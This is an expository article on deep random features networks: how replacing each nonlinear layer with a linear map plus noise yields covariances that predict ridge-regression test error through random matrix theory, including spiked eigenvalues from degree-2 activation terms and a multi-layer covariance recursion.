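# Predicting the test error of deep random networks from linearised activation covariances

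## The problem: test error of a network with random hidden layers

A deep random features model is a neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer of weights. The weights in all earlier layers are chosen at random before any data arrive and stay fixed. This makes the model simpler than networks in practical use, where training changes every layer, so a short calculation can often predict its error on new data without running the network, provided the network and its training set are both large. The calculation replaces each nonlinear layer with a linear one plus noise, works out how the outputs of the last hidden layer vary together, and puts the result into a formula from random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries.

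Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random features in 2007 to approximate kernel methods with less computation. Kernel methods make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between data points. Deep learning theorists took up the idea because every network has random layers before training. Random layers also approximate training in which the hidden weights barely move and the network behaves like its linearisation around the starting point. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*.

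A network with random hidden layers only loosely matches a lazily trained one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a lazily trained network still benefits somewhat from the small movements of its hidden weights. Practical networks also often operate far from the lazy regime, according to Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. The random model is still a standard stand-in for deep networks. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) used a version with one random layer to study when a large model trained only on a small model's flawed labels outperforms the small model. They chose it partly because a model's strength is then defined by its width alone.

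### The model and its training

The input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Omega_0$, which records how the coordinates vary together. Write $h_0 = x$ and $k_0 = d$. Each of the $L$ hidden layers then computes

$$h_\ell = \sigma_\ell\!\left(\frac{W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}}{\sqrt{k_{\ell-1}}}\right), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L.$$

Here $k_\ell$ is the width of layer $\ell$, and $W_\ell$ is a $k_\ell \times k_{\ell-1}$ matrix of independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance $\Delta_\ell$. The activation function $\sigma_\ell$, for instance tanh, acts on each coordinate separately. Dividing by $\sqrt{k_{\ell-1}}$ keeps the variance of the activation's input from growing with the width of the previous layer. In the first layer, for example, each coordinate of $W_1 x$ is a sum of $d$ terms, so its variance grows with $d$. After the division, the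 variance is about $\Delta_1 \operatorname{tr}(\Omega_0)/d$, which is $\Delta_1$ times the average variance of an input coordinate.

This is the notation of *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (Schröder, Cui and colleagues, 2023). *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2024) and *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2025) include the square root in the weights. Their basic weights have variance one over the width of the preceding layer, which corresponds to $\Delta_\ell = 1$.

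The outputs of a hidden layer are its activations. Those of the last hidden layer, the $k = k_L$ numbers in $h_L$, are the features from which the network predicts. It does so with a weighted sum,

$$\hat y(x) = \frac{\theta^\top h_L(x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

and the weight vector $\theta$ is the readout, the only part that training changes. To keep the algebra clean, theorists usually want every feature to average zero over the inputs. Odd activation functions such as tanh guarantee this. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, needs a constant subtracted: $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ when its input has unit variance.

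Given $n$ training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, ridge regression picks the readout that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left(y_i - \frac{\theta^\top h_L(x_i)}{\sqrt{k}}\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The second term, with $\lambda > 0$, penalises large weights. Since the hidden layers never change, this is ordinary linear regression on the features, nonlinear as those features are in $x$, and it has an explicit solution. Put the features of the training inputs side by side as the columns of a $k \times n$ matrix $X$, and the labels into a vector $y$. Then

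$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\left(\frac{XX^\top}{k} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X y .$$

Another convex loss, such as the logistic loss for binary labels, can replace the squared error. There is then usually no explicit solution, but because the problem is convex, an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

The labels come from a target function. In most of the theory it is a second random network, with its own depth, activation functions, weights and last-layer features $h^\star(x)$, of which there are $k^\star$:

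$$y = \frac{\theta_\star^\top h^\star(x)}{\sqrt{k^\star}} + \xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$. A target without hidden layers has $h^\star(x) = x$ and is a noisy linear function. At the other extreme the target and the learner share all their hidden layers, and only the target's readout $\theta_\star$ is unknown.

The test error $\epsilon_g$ is the average of $(y - \hat y(x))^2$ over pairs $(x, y)$ not used in training, and a learning curve plots it against the number of training samples. In one experiment by Schröder and colleagues, the learner had two hidden layers with activation $\tanh(2x)$, the target had one hidden layer with sign activation, and $\lambda$ was 0.001. Their theoretical learning curve passed through the simulated test errors, which they averaged over 20 runs at dimension $d = 1000$.

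That theory describes the proportional regime, in which the input dimension $d$, the widths $k_\ell$ and the sample size $n$ all go to infinity while the ratios $\alpha = n/d$ and $\gamma_\ell = k_\ell/d$ and the number of layers stay fixed. Learning curves therefore plot error against $\alpha$. Two related limits are easier to analyse but omit effects that matter here. If $n$ grows while the number of features stays fixed, as in classical statistics, the readout converges to the best possible one. If the widths grow while $n$ and $d$ stay fixed, the network becomes a kernel method, as Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023) recall in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*. When $n$, $d$ and the widths are comparable, the fit has about as many unknowns as data points, and chance patterns in the training set affect the error at leading order.

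### Population covariance and sample covariance

Take two features with mean zero and variance 1, and suppose the average of their product is 0.6. Their covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance matrix has two eigenvectors, which are directions it scales without rotating. They are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 1.6, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 0.4. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along the unit vector in that direction. The two features tend to rise and fall together, so the variance is four times as large along $(1,1)$ as along $(1,-1)$.

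In regression, weights are harder to learn along directions where the data vary less, because a penalty on the weights shrinks them more there. Suppose the labels are an exact weighted sum of the features, data are unlimited, and the fit minimises the average squared error plus 0.4 times the squared length of the weights. This fit recovers a fraction $1.6/(1.6+0.4) = 0.8$ of the true weight along $(1,1)$, but only $0.4/(0.4+0.4) = 0.5$ along $(1,-1)$.

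With unlimited data, the relevant matrix is the population covariance. For the activations of layer $\ell$ it is $\Omega_\ell = \mathbb{E}_x[h_\ell h_\ell^\top]$, where the average is over fresh inputs with the weights held fixed, so $\Omega_\ell$ depends on the particular weights drawn. Much of the older literature on deep random networks instead averages over the weights for fixed inputs. Cui and colleagues remark that far less was known about the fixed-weight case needed here.

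A learner with $n$ samples has the sample covariance $XX^\top/n$ instead, which is the average of $h_L h_L^\top$ over the training inputs. The two covariances are close when $n$ is much larger than the number of features, but not in the proportional regime, even in the simplest case.

Suppose we draw 2,000 samples of 1,000 independent features with unit variance. The population covariance is the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are 1. Each entry of the sample covariance is close to its true value. An off-diagonal entry, for example, typically has magnitude around $1/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.022$ instead of zero. But the matrix has a million entries, and their squared errors add up to about $1{,}000{,}000/2{,}000 = 500$. This sum equals the sum of the squared distances of the sample eigenvalues from 1. The mean squared distance over the 1,000 eigenvalues is therefore about one half, which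 is large given that the true eigenvalues are all 1.

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the limiting distribution exactly. With $c$ for the number of features divided by the number of samples, and $c$ below 1, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance fill the interval

$$\left[(1-\sqrt{c})^2,\ (1+\sqrt{c})^2\right].$$

At $c = 1/2$ the eigenvalues range from 0.086 to 2.91, so the sample seems to vary 34 times as much in some directions as in others, although the true variance is the same in every direction. Even with a hundred samples per feature, the eigenvalues range from 0.81 to 1.21. If there are fewer samples than features, a fraction $1 - 1/c$ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, since $n$ samples cannot vary in more than $n$ directions. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, stress that the law holds for any data whose entries are independent with mean zero,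 unit variance and light tails, whether or not they are Gaussian.

Ridge regression shrinks the weights according to these spurious differences. With the same penalty of 0.4 and noiseless labels, it keeps 88% of the true weight along the direction with the largest sample variance and 18% along the one with the smallest. With the population covariance, it would keep 71% in every direction. A theory of the test error has to account for this distortion for features whose true covariance is far from the identity.

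### Three covariances and the squared error

Three population covariances recur from here on:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[h_L h_L^\top\big], \qquad \Psi = \mathbb{E}\big[h^\star h^{\star\top}\big], \qquad \Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[h^\star h_L^\top\big].$$

$\Omega$, short for $\Omega_L$, is the covariance matrix of the learner's features, and $\Psi$ is that of the target's features. $\Phi$ holds the covariances between the two sets, with one row per target feature and one column per learner feature. (The 2024 paper by Schröder and colleagues uses the transpose.) If $\Phi$ were zero, no linear readout of the learner's features could do better than always predicting zero.

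For squared loss these matrices contain everything about the distribution of the features that the test error of a given readout depends on. To see it, fix $\theta$ and write out the error on a fresh input:

$$\epsilon_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{\theta_\star^\top h^\star}{\sqrt{k^\star}} + \xi - \frac{\theta^\top h_L}{\sqrt{k}}\right)^2 .$$

Multiply out the square. The noise is independent of the features and averages zero, so its cross terms vanish and it contributes only $\tau^2$. In each remaining term the weight vectors are constants, and the average acts on a product of two features:

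$$\epsilon_g(\theta) = \underbrace{\frac{\theta_\star^\top \Psi\, \theta_\star}{k^\star}}_{\rho} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\theta^\top \Omega\, \theta}{k}}_{q} \;-\; 2\,\underbrace{\frac{\theta_\star^\top \Phi\, \theta}{\sqrt{k^\star k}}}_{m} \;+\; \tau^2 .$$

The names $\rho$, $q$ and $m$ come from *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021). Here $\rho$ is the variance of the target's signal, $q$ is the variance of the prediction, and $m$ is the covariance between them. The expression for the error in these terms is exact, so a given readout has the same squared test error on two feature maps if the three matrices are the same for both, even if the maps differ in every other respect, such as the shape of their distributions or how triples of features interact.

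If the target and the learner use the same features, all three matrices equal $\Omega$ and the expression simplifies to $(\theta - \theta_\star)^\top \Omega\, (\theta - \theta_\star)/k + \tau^2$. In the example with two features, a mistake of $(1,1)$ in the readout then adds $3.2/2 = 1.6$ to the test error, and a mistake of $(1,-1)$ adds 0.4. Ridge regression makes its larger mistakes along $(1,-1)$, where they add less to the test error.

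The identity also holds for the fitted readout $\hat\theta$, because a fresh test input is independent of the training set. But it does not determine $\hat\theta$, which depends on the training features through $XX^\top$ and $Xy$, so the shape of the features' distribution could still affect the test error. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that, in the proportional regime, the test error stays the same if we replace the features and the target's signal with jointly Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. This claim needs a proof or, failing that, good numerical evidence.

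### From activation function to test error

The prediction has three steps. The first computes two numbers for each activation function: $\kappa_1$, the slope of its best linear fit under a Gaussian input, and $\kappa_*$, the standard deviation of the residual. (Akhtiamov and colleagues write $\rho_{\ell,1}$ and $\rho_{\ell,2}$.) Once the variance of the input is known, these are one-dimensional integrals that a computer can evaluate to any accuracy. This step is approximate because the input to the activation function is exactly Gaussian in the first layer but only nearly so in deeper layers.

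The second link uses these numbers and the weight matrices to construct a linearised covariance $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$ that approximates $\Omega$, and similar approximations to $\Psi$ and $\Phi$. As the network grows, the sum of the squared differences between all the entries of $\Omega$ and $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$ should stay bounded, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $n$, while the sum of the squared entries of $\Omega$ itself grows in proportion to the width. A few eigenvalues out of a thousand may then be noticeably wrong, but most must be accurate. Schröder and colleagues proved this in 2024 for networks with two hidden layers, but it is a conjecture for deeper ones.

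The third link goes from the covariances to the test error. For ridge regression, the same paper proves that a deterministic formula matches the test error up to a difference that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem assumes a fixed penalty $\lambda > 0$ and features that have mean zero and do not change abruptly with the input. For Gaussian inputs, Lipschitz activation functions, which have bounded slope, are enough to prevent such abrupt changes. The theorem treats $\Omega$, $\Psi$ and $\Phi$ as given, however they are obtained. Schröder and colleagues conjectured the corresponding statement for general convex losses in 2023 and supported it with simulations.

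Because the last two links are separate, an experimenter can find out which one has failed when a predicted learning curve doesn't match the simulated one. They can estimate the three covariances directly from a large number of fresh inputs and put these estimates into the formula. If the new prediction matches the simulation, the linearisation was at fault. If it still doesn't match, this suggests that Gaussian equivalence has failed or that the network is too small for the limit to describe.

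## Replacing one nonlinear layer by a linear map plus noise

Take a single hidden layer with $k$ units, $h = \sigma(Wx/\sqrt d)$. Its population covariance $\Omega = \mathbb{E}_x[hh^\top]$ has $k^2$ entries, and each entry is an average over a pair of correlated inputs to a nonlinear function. In high dimension these averages simplify so much that the whole matrix is close to

$$\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}} = \kappa_1^2\, \frac{W\Omega_0 W^\top}{d} + \kappa_*^2\, I .$$

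The activation function enters only through the two numbers $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_*$. The derivation below follows Cui and colleagues, who allow any input covariance $\Omega_0$ for which $\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_0)/d$ and $\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_0^2)/d$ stay finite and nonzero as $d$ grows.

### Two units at a time

Unit $i$ first computes its pre-activation $u_i = w_i^\top x/\sqrt d$, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W$, and then applies $\sigma$. The weights are fixed and $x$ is Gaussian, so any two pre-activations are exactly jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their variances and covariance therefore determine everything about them:

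$$\operatorname{Var}(u_i) = \frac{w_i^\top \Omega_0 w_i}{d}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(u_i,u_j) = \frac{w_i^\top \Omega_0 w_j}{d}.$$

Over random draws of the weights, a unit's variance has mean $r = \Delta \operatorname{tr}(\Omega_0)/d$ and a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt d$. The covariance of two different units has mean zero and is also of order $1/\sqrt d$. For example, with $d = 1000$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\Omega_0 = I$, a typical variance is $1 \pm 0.045$ and a typical covariance is $\pm 0.032$. So all units have nearly the same variance, and different units are nearly uncorrelated.

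For an off-diagonal entry of $\Omega$, let $u$ and $v$ have variance $r$ and a small covariance $c$. Their joint density is

$$p(u,v) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{r^2-c^2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{r u^2 + r v^2 - 2c\,uv}{2(r^2-c^2)}\right).$$

The factor $r^2 - c^2$ depends on $c$ only through its square. To first order in $c$, only the cross term $uv$ matters, and the density becomes two independent Gaussian densities times a correction:

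$$p(u,v) \approx p_r(u)\,p_r(v)\left(1 + \frac{c}{r^2}\,uv\right).$$

Multiply by $\sigma(u)\sigma(v)$ and integrate. Each term splits into a product of two identical one-dimensional averages, with $z$ Gaussian of variance $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\big)^2 + \frac{c}{r^2}\big(\mathbb{E}[z\,\sigma(z)]\big)^2 + O(c^2).$$

(The printed version in Cui and colleagues has $1/r$ in place of $1/r^2$, a misprint.) The first term is zero because the activation function averages zero. Now define

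$$\kappa_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,\sigma(z)]}{r},$$

and the off-diagonal entry is $\Omega_{ij} = \kappa_1^2\, w_i^\top\Omega_0 w_j/d$, up to an error of order $1/d$.

On the diagonal there is no small parameter, since a unit is perfectly correlated with itself. The entry is the full variance $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$, whereas the linear expression gives only $r\kappa_1^2$. The difference is

$$\kappa_*^2 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2] - r\,\kappa_1^2 .$$

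It is never negative, and it is zero only if $\sigma$ is linear. Adding it to every diagonal entry gives $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$.

The sign function allows a direct check, because its average has a closed form. For two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(u)\operatorname{sign}(v)] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho .$$

At $\rho = 0.03$ the exact value is 0.019101, and the linear term $(2/\pi)\rho$ is 0.019099. At $\rho = 1$ the exact value is 1 and the linear term is 0.637, and the difference of 0.363 is $\kappa_*^2$.

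The same expansion gives the covariances between the learner's units and those of a one-layer target with its own independent weights $W_\star$ and slope $\kappa_1^\star$. A learner unit never coincides with a target unit, so the diagonal needs no correction:

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{lin}} = \kappa_1^\star\kappa_1\, \frac{W_\star\Omega_0W^\top}{d}.$$

### Where each degree of the activation function goes

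Hermite polynomials show what happens to the rest of the activation function. The first four are $1$, $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. Any two of different degree are uncorrelated when $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, which makes them the natural building blocks for functions of Gaussian inputs. Let $H_n$ be the polynomial of degree $n$, divided by $\sqrt{n!}$ so that its mean square is 1. An activation function with mean zero then has the expansion

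$$\sigma(\sqrt r\, z) = c_1 H_1(z) + c_2 H_2(z) + c_3 H_3(z) + \cdots, \qquad c_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\sqrt r\,z)\,H_n(z)\big].$$

The first coefficient is $c_1 = \sqrt r\,\kappa_1$. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$, where $z$ has variance $r$. Therefore $\kappa_*^2 = c_2^2 + c_3^2 + \cdots$.

For two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, the average of $H_m(z)H_n(z')$ is $\rho^n$ if $m = n$ and zero otherwise. The covariance of two units with variance $r$ and correlation $\rho_{ij}$ is therefore a power series:

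$$\Omega_{ij} = c_1^2\,\rho_{ij} + c_2^2\,\rho_{ij}^2 + c_3^2\,\rho_{ij}^3 + \cdots .$$

On the diagonal, $\rho_{ii} = 1$, so every degree contributes its full variance. Off the diagonal, $\rho_{ij}$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, so each successive degree is smaller by that factor. Degree 1 thus produces the matrix $W\Omega_0W^\top/d$, and the higher degrees together add $\kappa_*^2$ to the diagonal. Schröder and colleagues truncate a series of this kind after its first term in their 2024 proof.

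The off-diagonal entries are small even at degree 1, but there are too many to ignore. With $\Omega_0 = I$, the squares of the degree-1 terms add up to about $c_1^4 k^2/d$, which grows in proportion to the size of the network, as does the sum of the squared diagonal entries. At degree 2 the sum is about $3c_2^4k^2/d^2$, which stays constant, and from degree 3 on it goes to zero.

### Values for common activation functions

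At $r = 1$ the coefficients are as follows. The values for tanh come from numerical integration, the others from exact formulas.

| Activation function | $\kappa_1$ | $\kappa_1^2$ | $\kappa_*^2$ | $c_2^2$ | Linear share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\operatorname{sign}(z)$ | 0.798 | 0.637 | 0.363 | 0 | 64% |
| ReLU minus its mean | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 73% |
| $\tanh(z)$ | 0.606 | 0.367 | 0.027 | 0 | 93% |
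| $\tanh(2z)$ | 0.729 | 0.532 | 0.103 | 0 | 84% |
| $z^2-1$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

Odd functions such as sign and tanh have no even-degree terms, so their $c_2$ is zero. But for ReLU, the degree-2 term accounts for almost 90% of $\kappa_*^2$.

The coefficients also depend on the size of the pre-activations. Larger weights push more pre-activations into the flat parts of tanh. If $r$ rises from 1 to 4, $\kappa_1$ falls from 0.606 to 0.365 and the linear share of the variance falls from 93% to 84%, which is also the share for $\tanh(2z)$ at $r = 1$.

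For the activation $z^2-1$, the linear part vanishes and $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$ is $2I$. Unless the target shares the hidden layer, $\Phi^{\mathrm{lin}}$ is also zero, so the linearised theory predicts that a readout of these features can learn nothing about the target.

### What "linearised" means

Linearisation here means replacing the layer by a linear map plus noise, not replacing the activation function by its tangent. The tangent to tanh at zero has slope 1, so at $r = 1$ it would give each feature a variance of 1, when the true variance is 0.394. For the sign function, the tangent is flat wherever it exists, so it would give no signal.

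The slope $\kappa_1$ is the number $a$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}[(\sigma(z) - az)^2]$, which gives the best linear fit to $\sigma$ over the whole Gaussian distribution of $z$. Integration by parts shows that $\kappa_1$ also equals the average slope $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)]$. ReLU has slope 0 for negative $z$ and slope 1 for positive $z$, each with probability one half, so its $\kappa_1$ is one half.

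The part that the linear fit misses, $\sigma(z) - \kappa_1 z$, remains in the calculation as variance. A noisy linear layer makes this concrete:

$$\tilde h = \kappa_1\,\frac{Wx}{\sqrt d} + \kappa_*\,\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn afresh for every input. Its covariance over inputs and noise is exactly $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$.

In the original layer, the residual is a fixed function of the pre-activation rather than independent noise, although it is uncorrelated with the pre-activation. It also need not be Gaussian. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, gives a cubic activation function on the complex numbers whose residual has a fourth moment 22 times that of a Gaussian with the same variance. The noisy layer works as a substitute because the residuals of different units are almost uncorrelated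 and the quantities of interest combine many units, but it does not reproduce the value of any single feature.

The neural tangent kernel, which describes the lazy training mentioned earlier, comes from expanding the network's output to first order in the weights around their initial values. This expansion is linear in the change of the weights but still nonlinear in the input $x$. The one-layer formula above instead keeps the hidden weights fixed and makes the dependence on $x$ linear.

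### How large the error is

The off-diagonal entries of $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$ are still wrong by about $1/d$. The diagonal entries are wrong by about $1/\sqrt d$, because the variances of the pre-activations differ slightly from $r$. There are $k^2$ off-diagonal errors with squares of order $1/d^2$, and $k$ diagonal errors with squares of order $1/d$. When $k$ is proportional to $d$, the squared errors in each group sum to order 1.

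The error has Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of order 1, while $\Omega$ has norm of order $\sqrt d$, consistent with the bound that Schröder and colleagues proved.

For ReLU with $d = k = 1000$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\Omega_0 = I$, a typical off-diagonal entry of $\Omega$ is 0.008 in magnitude, and the neglected degree-2 term adds about 0.00008 to it. The error has a Frobenius norm of about 0.2, compared with 13 for $\Omega$. At $d = k = 100{,}000$, the norm of the error would still be about 0.2, but the norm of $\Omega$ would be 134.

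A small Frobenius error keeps most eigenvalues accurate. If we sort the eigenvalues of the activation covariance and its linearised version by size and compare them one by one, their squared differences add up to no more than the squared Frobenius error. In the example with $d = 1000$, this sum is at most about 0.04, so no more than four of the thousand eigenvalues can be wrong by more than 0.1.

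### History of the spectral result

The one-variable version dates from 1952, long before its use for neural networks. The engineer Julian Bussgang showed that passing a Gaussian signal through a nonlinear device only multiplies its correlations with other Gaussian signals by a constant, which is $\kappa_1$ in the notation used here.

The matrix version began with kernel matrices, whose entries are a nonlinear function of the inner product of each pair of data points. According to Kanazawa, El Karoui showed in 2010 that for smooth kernels such a matrix behaves like a rescaled sample covariance matrix plus a multiple of the identity, up to a correction of finite rank. In 2013 Cheng and Singer extended the analysis to kernels with jumps and found that the limiting eigenvalue distribution depends only on the linear coefficient and the total variance of a Hermite-type expansion.

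In *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017), Pennington and Worah studied random features formed by applying an activation function to every entry of the product of a Gaussian weight matrix and a Gaussian data matrix. They derived a quartic equation for the eigenvalue distribution of the features' sample covariance. The activation function enters the equation only through $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$ and $r\kappa_1^2$. If $\kappa_1 = 0$, the distribution reduces to the Marchenko–Pastur law, as it would for independent features.

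Pennington and Worah suggested that such activation functions might help training because they leave the eigenvalue distribution of the data unchanged when the layer is as wide as the input. But these functions would be a poor choice for a network that trains only its readout, as the example of $z^2-1$ shows.

In 2019, Sandrine Péché found a simpler description of the same limit as the eigenvalue distribution of a linear model, $\kappa_1 WX/\sqrt d + \kappa_* Z$, where $Z$ is independent Gaussian noise. This is the noisy linear layer applied to a whole data set, with the inputs as the columns of $X$.

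In 2026 Kanazawa extended the result to complex numbers, where the best linear fit needs one coefficient for the pre-activation and another for its complex conjugate. The real and imaginary parts of the noise may also be correlated or differ in variance. Kanazawa proved that the eigenvalue distributions agree when the pre-activations are circularly symmetric in the limit. The claim that the test errors also agree is a conjecture.

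### An isolated eigenvalue from the degree-2 term

The error in $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$ can move a few eigenvalues by an amount that does not shrink as the network grows. A theorem about the limiting distribution of the $k$ eigenvalues does not rule this out, because moving one or two of them does not change the limit.

The degree-2 term in the series for $\Omega_{ij}$ is $c_2^2\rho_{ij}^2$. Unlike the degree-1 term it is never negative, so it does not average out over pairs of units. With $\Omega_0 = I$, the average of $\rho_{ij}^2$ is $1/d$, and every off-diagonal entry gains about $c_2^2/d$. A matrix whose entries all equal $c_2^2/d$ has rank one. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is

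$$c_2^2\,\frac{k}{d},$$

and its eigenvector has equal entries. Each entry is tiny, but there are enough of them to shift the variance along this direction by an amount of order 1. For other input covariances, $(\operatorname{tr}\Omega_0)^2/\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_0^2)$ takes the place of $d$. This ratio is smaller than $d$ when some input directions have more variance than others, so the shift is then larger.

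The shift comes from the length of the input. A longer $x$ makes all pre-activations larger in magnitude. If $\sigma$ has a degree-2 part, all features then change together, and their sum depends on $\lVert x\rVert^2$. The length varies little between inputs, but summing over $k$ units amplifies the variation.

The rows of $W$ also differ slightly in length, so subtracting one constant from every unit leaves the features with small nonzero means. These means add a second rank-one term to $\Omega$, in a different direction but of the same size, $c_2^2k/d$. Subtracting each feature's own mean would remove it.

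For $z^2-1$ with $k = d$, all eigenvalues of the linearised covariance equal 2. Nearly all eigenvalues of the true covariance are close to 2, but two are close to 4.

When $\kappa_1$ is not zero, the eigenvalues of the linear part are spread out, and the extra term may not be large enough to push one beyond them. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, found the threshold for the matrix of inner products between the feature vectors of different data points. Weights and inputs are both Gaussian here, so exchanging their roles gives the threshold for $\Omega$. At $r = 1$ an eigenvalue separates only if

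$$c_2^2\,\frac{k}{d} > \kappa_1^2\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\right).$$

This is impossible at any width if $c_2^2$ is no larger than $\kappa_1^2$. That is the case for ReLU, where $c_2^2$ is 0.080 and $\kappa_1^2$ is 0.250, and for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. For an activation function with $c_2^2 = 2\kappa_1^2$, it would require more units than input dimensions.

Many papers avoid the problem by assumption. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, require $\mathbb{E}[\sigma''(z)] = 0$, which is the same as $c_2 = 0$ and holds for every odd activation function. This condition excludes eigenvalues that they call "uninformative" because such eigenvalues can appear even when the data have no structure.

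The distributions of the weights and inputs also matter. Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, studied the sample covariance for the activation $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. If all weights and input coordinates are $\pm1$, every row of $W$ and every input has the same length, and no eigenvalue separates from the rest. With Gaussian weights and inputs, one eigenvalue separates if there are enough samples, which for $k = d$ means $n > d$. At $n = 4d$, the isolated eigenvalue is at 2.5 and the others extend up to 2.25.

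### When a learning curve would notice

One or two eigenvalues out of $k$ have a negligible effect on averages over the whole spectrum. They matter to the test error only if a substantial part of the target's variance lies along their eigenvectors.

A target with independent random readout weights spreads its weight evenly over all $k$ directions, so a single direction with an eigenvalue of order 1 contributes only about $1/k$ of the target's variance. With a thousand units, that is about 0.1%.

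Structured labels can also be nearly orthogonal to these directions. Cranston and colleagues studied data in four clusters, where each class consists of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, so no linear function of the input can separate the classes. They proved that if the clusters stay at a fixed distance and $n$ is proportional to $d$, the eigenvectors of all isolated eigenvalues become orthogonal to the labels. In a simulation with 5,000 points in 15,000 dimensions, these eigenvectors showed which cluster a point belonged to, but a linear readout of them could not recover its class.

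Some evidence points the other way. Benigni and Péché cite simulations by Louart, Liao and Couillet in which the test error was lower when an isolated eigenvalue lay further from the rest. Benigni and Péché suggest that these eigenvalues may reflect general features of the data, but they prove nothing about test error.

The degree-2 term matters most clearly when the target depends on the length of the input. This can happen unintentionally, for instance if all the readout weights of a ReLU target are positive. Suppose they all equal 1, and the target's hidden layer has $k = d$ units with the mean subtracted. The linearised covariance gives a signal variance of 0.34, but the true variance is 0.42, about 23% more, even though no eigenvalue of the ReLU covariance is isolated.

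## Carrying the covariance through many layers

The one-layer formula turns the covariance of a layer's inputs into the covariance of its outputs. In a deep network the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next, so we can apply the formula repeatedly. We recompute its two coefficients at every layer because they depend on the variance of the pre-activations, which changes with depth.

### The recursion

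Let $\kappa_{1,\ell}$ and $\kappa_{*,\ell}$ be the linear and noise coefficients of layer $\ell$. Start from $\Omega_0^{\mathrm{lin}} = \Omega_0$ and $r_1 = \Delta_1 \operatorname{tr}(\Omega_0)/d$. Then go through the layers in order, and at each one do three things, with $z$ Gaussian of mean zero and variance $r_\ell$:

1. Compute the coefficients:
$$\kappa_{1,\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,\sigma_\ell(z)]}{r_\ell}, \qquad \kappa_{*,\ell}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma_\ell(z)^2] - r_\ell\,\kappa_{1,\ell}^2 .$$
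2. Update the covariance:
$$\Omega_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}} = \kappa_{1,\ell}^2\, \frac{W_\ell\,\Omega_{\ell-1}^{\mathrm{lin}}\,W_\ell^\top}{k_{\ell-1}} + \kappa_{*,\ell}^2\, I .$$
3. Compute the variance of the next layer's pre-activations:
$$r_{\ell+1} = \Delta_{\ell+1}\, \mathbb{E}[\sigma_\ell(z)^2].$$

This is the recursion of Cui and colleagues. (In the 2023 paper by Schröder and colleagues, the printed formula for $r_1$ divides by $d$ once too often.)

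The third step follows from the same averaging as in the first layer. A pre-activation in layer $\ell+1$ is $w^\top h_\ell/\sqrt{k_\ell}$, so its variance is $w^\top\Omega_\ell w/k_\ell$. For a random row $w$ this is close to $\Delta_{\ell+1}\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_\ell)/k_\ell$, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_\ell)/k_\ell$ is the mean square of the activations in layer $\ell$. All the $r_\ell$ and coefficients depend only on the activation functions, the weight variances and the average variance of the input, so we can compute them before drawing any weights.

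The one-layer derivation allowed any input covariance for which $\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_0)/d$ and $\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_0^2)/d$ stay finite and nonzero. Cui and colleagues check that $\Omega_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}}$ also meets this condition in later layers.

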